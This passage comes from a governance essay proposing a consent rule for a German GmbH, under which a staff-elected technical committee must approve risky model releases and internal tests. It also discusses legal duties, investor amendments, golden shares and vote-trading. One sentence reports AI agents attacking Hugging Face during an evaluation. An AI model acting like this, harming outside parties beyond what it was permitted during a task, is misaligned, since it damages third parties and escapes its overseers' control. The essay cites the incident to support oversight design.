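Electing employees to American boards would still raise practical problems. Most directors stand for election every year, so an employee would have to campaign often while doing another job. Few workforces have works councils or unions that could produce candidates, and the National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections, lacks the resources for thousands more ballots. Strine and colleagues would have the Securities and Exchange Commission set the rules for campaigns and leave disputes to state courts, which already settle contested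 shareholder votes quickly. They also raise the possibility of three-year terms.

An AI developer that acted voluntarily could solve some of these problems. It could choose a three-year term and pay for the ballot, and the signatures under *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that it would find candidates. American law would also let it create the seat, because a Delaware corporation can give one class of shares the right to elect directors, as Anthropic did for its trust. A staff association could hold such shares.

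Directors' legal duties are a greater obstacle. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may help employees or the public only if doing so also has some rational benefit for shareholders, and when the company is sold, they must seek the highest price. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also consider the other people the company affects, even in a sale. A staff-elected director of such a company would have much firmer grounds for opposing a dangerous release, although only shareholders could sue to enforce the duty.

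Rieble warned that American labour law would treat voluntary German-style codetermination as an unfair labour practice, because a body so close to the employer would compete with independent unions. The ban applies to bodies that deal with the employer about matters such as pay and working conditions, so a committee that considered only the safety of AI models would probably fall outside it.

### A model rule for a GmbH

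Neither proposal sets out how an employee member would stop an unsafe model. The rule below does so for a GmbH with 300 employees and a voluntary board. Its figures are only examples.

1. **Consent:** The managers need the consent of a technical committee before they release a model above a stated risk level, or test it with access to tools and the internet. A model is above that level if it took more than a set amount of computing power to train or failed any test on a list that the board approves each year.
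2. **Committee:** It has three members, one elected by the research staff, one chosen by the shareholders and one outside specialist. Two votes are enough for consent, and the managers must hand over all test records two weeks earlier.
3. **Experts:** An independent laboratory examines every model above the risk level. The committee has €500,000 a year for further advice, and any member may spend part of it without asking the others.
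4. **Election:** Research staff in every country elect their member by secret ballot for three years. Managers who take part in release decisions cannot stand.
5. **Protection:** The company cannot dismiss the member during the term or for a year afterwards, except for a serious breach of duty. The member's pay rises in line with that of comparable colleagues.

The rule covers internal tests because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which a rule about releases would not have covered. It has two triggers because managers could avoid a limit on computing power by keeping a model just below it. That limit could be 10²⁵ training operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

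Researchers have their own ballot because sales and support staff could easily outvote them in a general one. That ballot leaves out the support staff who hear from fraud victims, so the committee should also receive a regular summary of complaints. Unions could probably nominate candidates, since in 1982 the Federal Court of Justice upheld their right to campaign in elections to a voluntary council at the Carl Zeiss foundation.

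The company has to write the job protection into the member's employment contract, because the 1976 Act protects only members who hold seats under it. The rule on pay prevents managers from punishing the member or buying the member's goodwill, as Volkswagen's managers bought Klaus Volkert's.

The rule would be weaker in an AG. Bachmann and colleagues note that an AG's supervisory board decides for itself whether to form committees, so the articles cannot create one. The board could add the rule to its rules of procedure, but a majority of its members could delete it at the next meeting.

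### If investors amend the articles

If the founders of this GmbH hold 55% of the votes and two funds hold 45%, neither side can abolish the committee alone, because amending the articles takes three quarters of the votes cast. Overriding a refusal also takes three quarters by default. The articles should state that the shareholders cannot bypass a refusal by instructing the managers to release the model, because an ordinary instruction needs only a simple majority.

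Then the company runs short of money. A new investor offers €200 million on condition that the company abolish the committee, and the founders and funds all vote for the change. The rule fails under the same pressure that makes an unsafe release tempting. The amendment takes effect only when it appears in the public commercial register, so the staff could find out and threaten to leave. The elected member would lose the seat but keep the job protection, because it is in the employment contract.

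The founders could prevent this by creating one share whose holder must consent to any change to the rule. The Collective Intelligence Project calls this a golden share and would give it to an outside organisation committed to the company's values. A foundation that neither sells AI nor invests in it could hold the share. The holder would also need a veto over any sale of the business, merger or change of legal form, because otherwise the owners could move the models into a new company.

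A golden share could make it harder to raise money. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that investors are wary of trust ownership, a related way to protect a company's mission, and advises companies to adopt it early, before powerful shareholders can object. Founders are most likely to accept a golden share when they have few investors and have not yet built a dangerous model.

Once the company has more than 500 employees, the 2004 Act determines who elects the employee members of its supervisory board, so the researchers lose their separate ballot for those seats. The technical committee could probably continue as an advisory board (Beirat).

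### If the elected member sides with management

An elected researcher may vote for a model that failed its test because they hold share options, feel loyal to the team that built it, or sincerely agree with the managers. If the shareholders' member also votes yes, the model goes ahead by two votes to one.

The member might also trade the vote. Rieble describes works council members who also sit on supervisory boards and, when managers need their votes on something else, raise demands they could not win in the workplace. He expects consent requirements to encourage such deals and sees almost no legal remedy. A researcher could similarly accept a risky release in return for more computing time for the safety team. That might improve safety in the long run, but customers would still receive the risky model.

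The rule already limits the damage, because the laboratory examines the model whether or not the elected member asks for it. The company could also require all three votes when the laboratory confirms a failed test, so that the managers would have to convince the outside specialist as well. The holder of the golden share should choose the specialist, since the managers would probably pick a lenient one.

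The research staff could also have the right to recall their member. This would help if the member no longer represented their views, but a recall takes weeks, and the staff may not know about the failed test because the member must normally keep it secret. A recall would not help if most of the researchers also wanted the release, since the member would then be representing them faithfully. In that case, only the specialist or the shareholders' member could still refuse.
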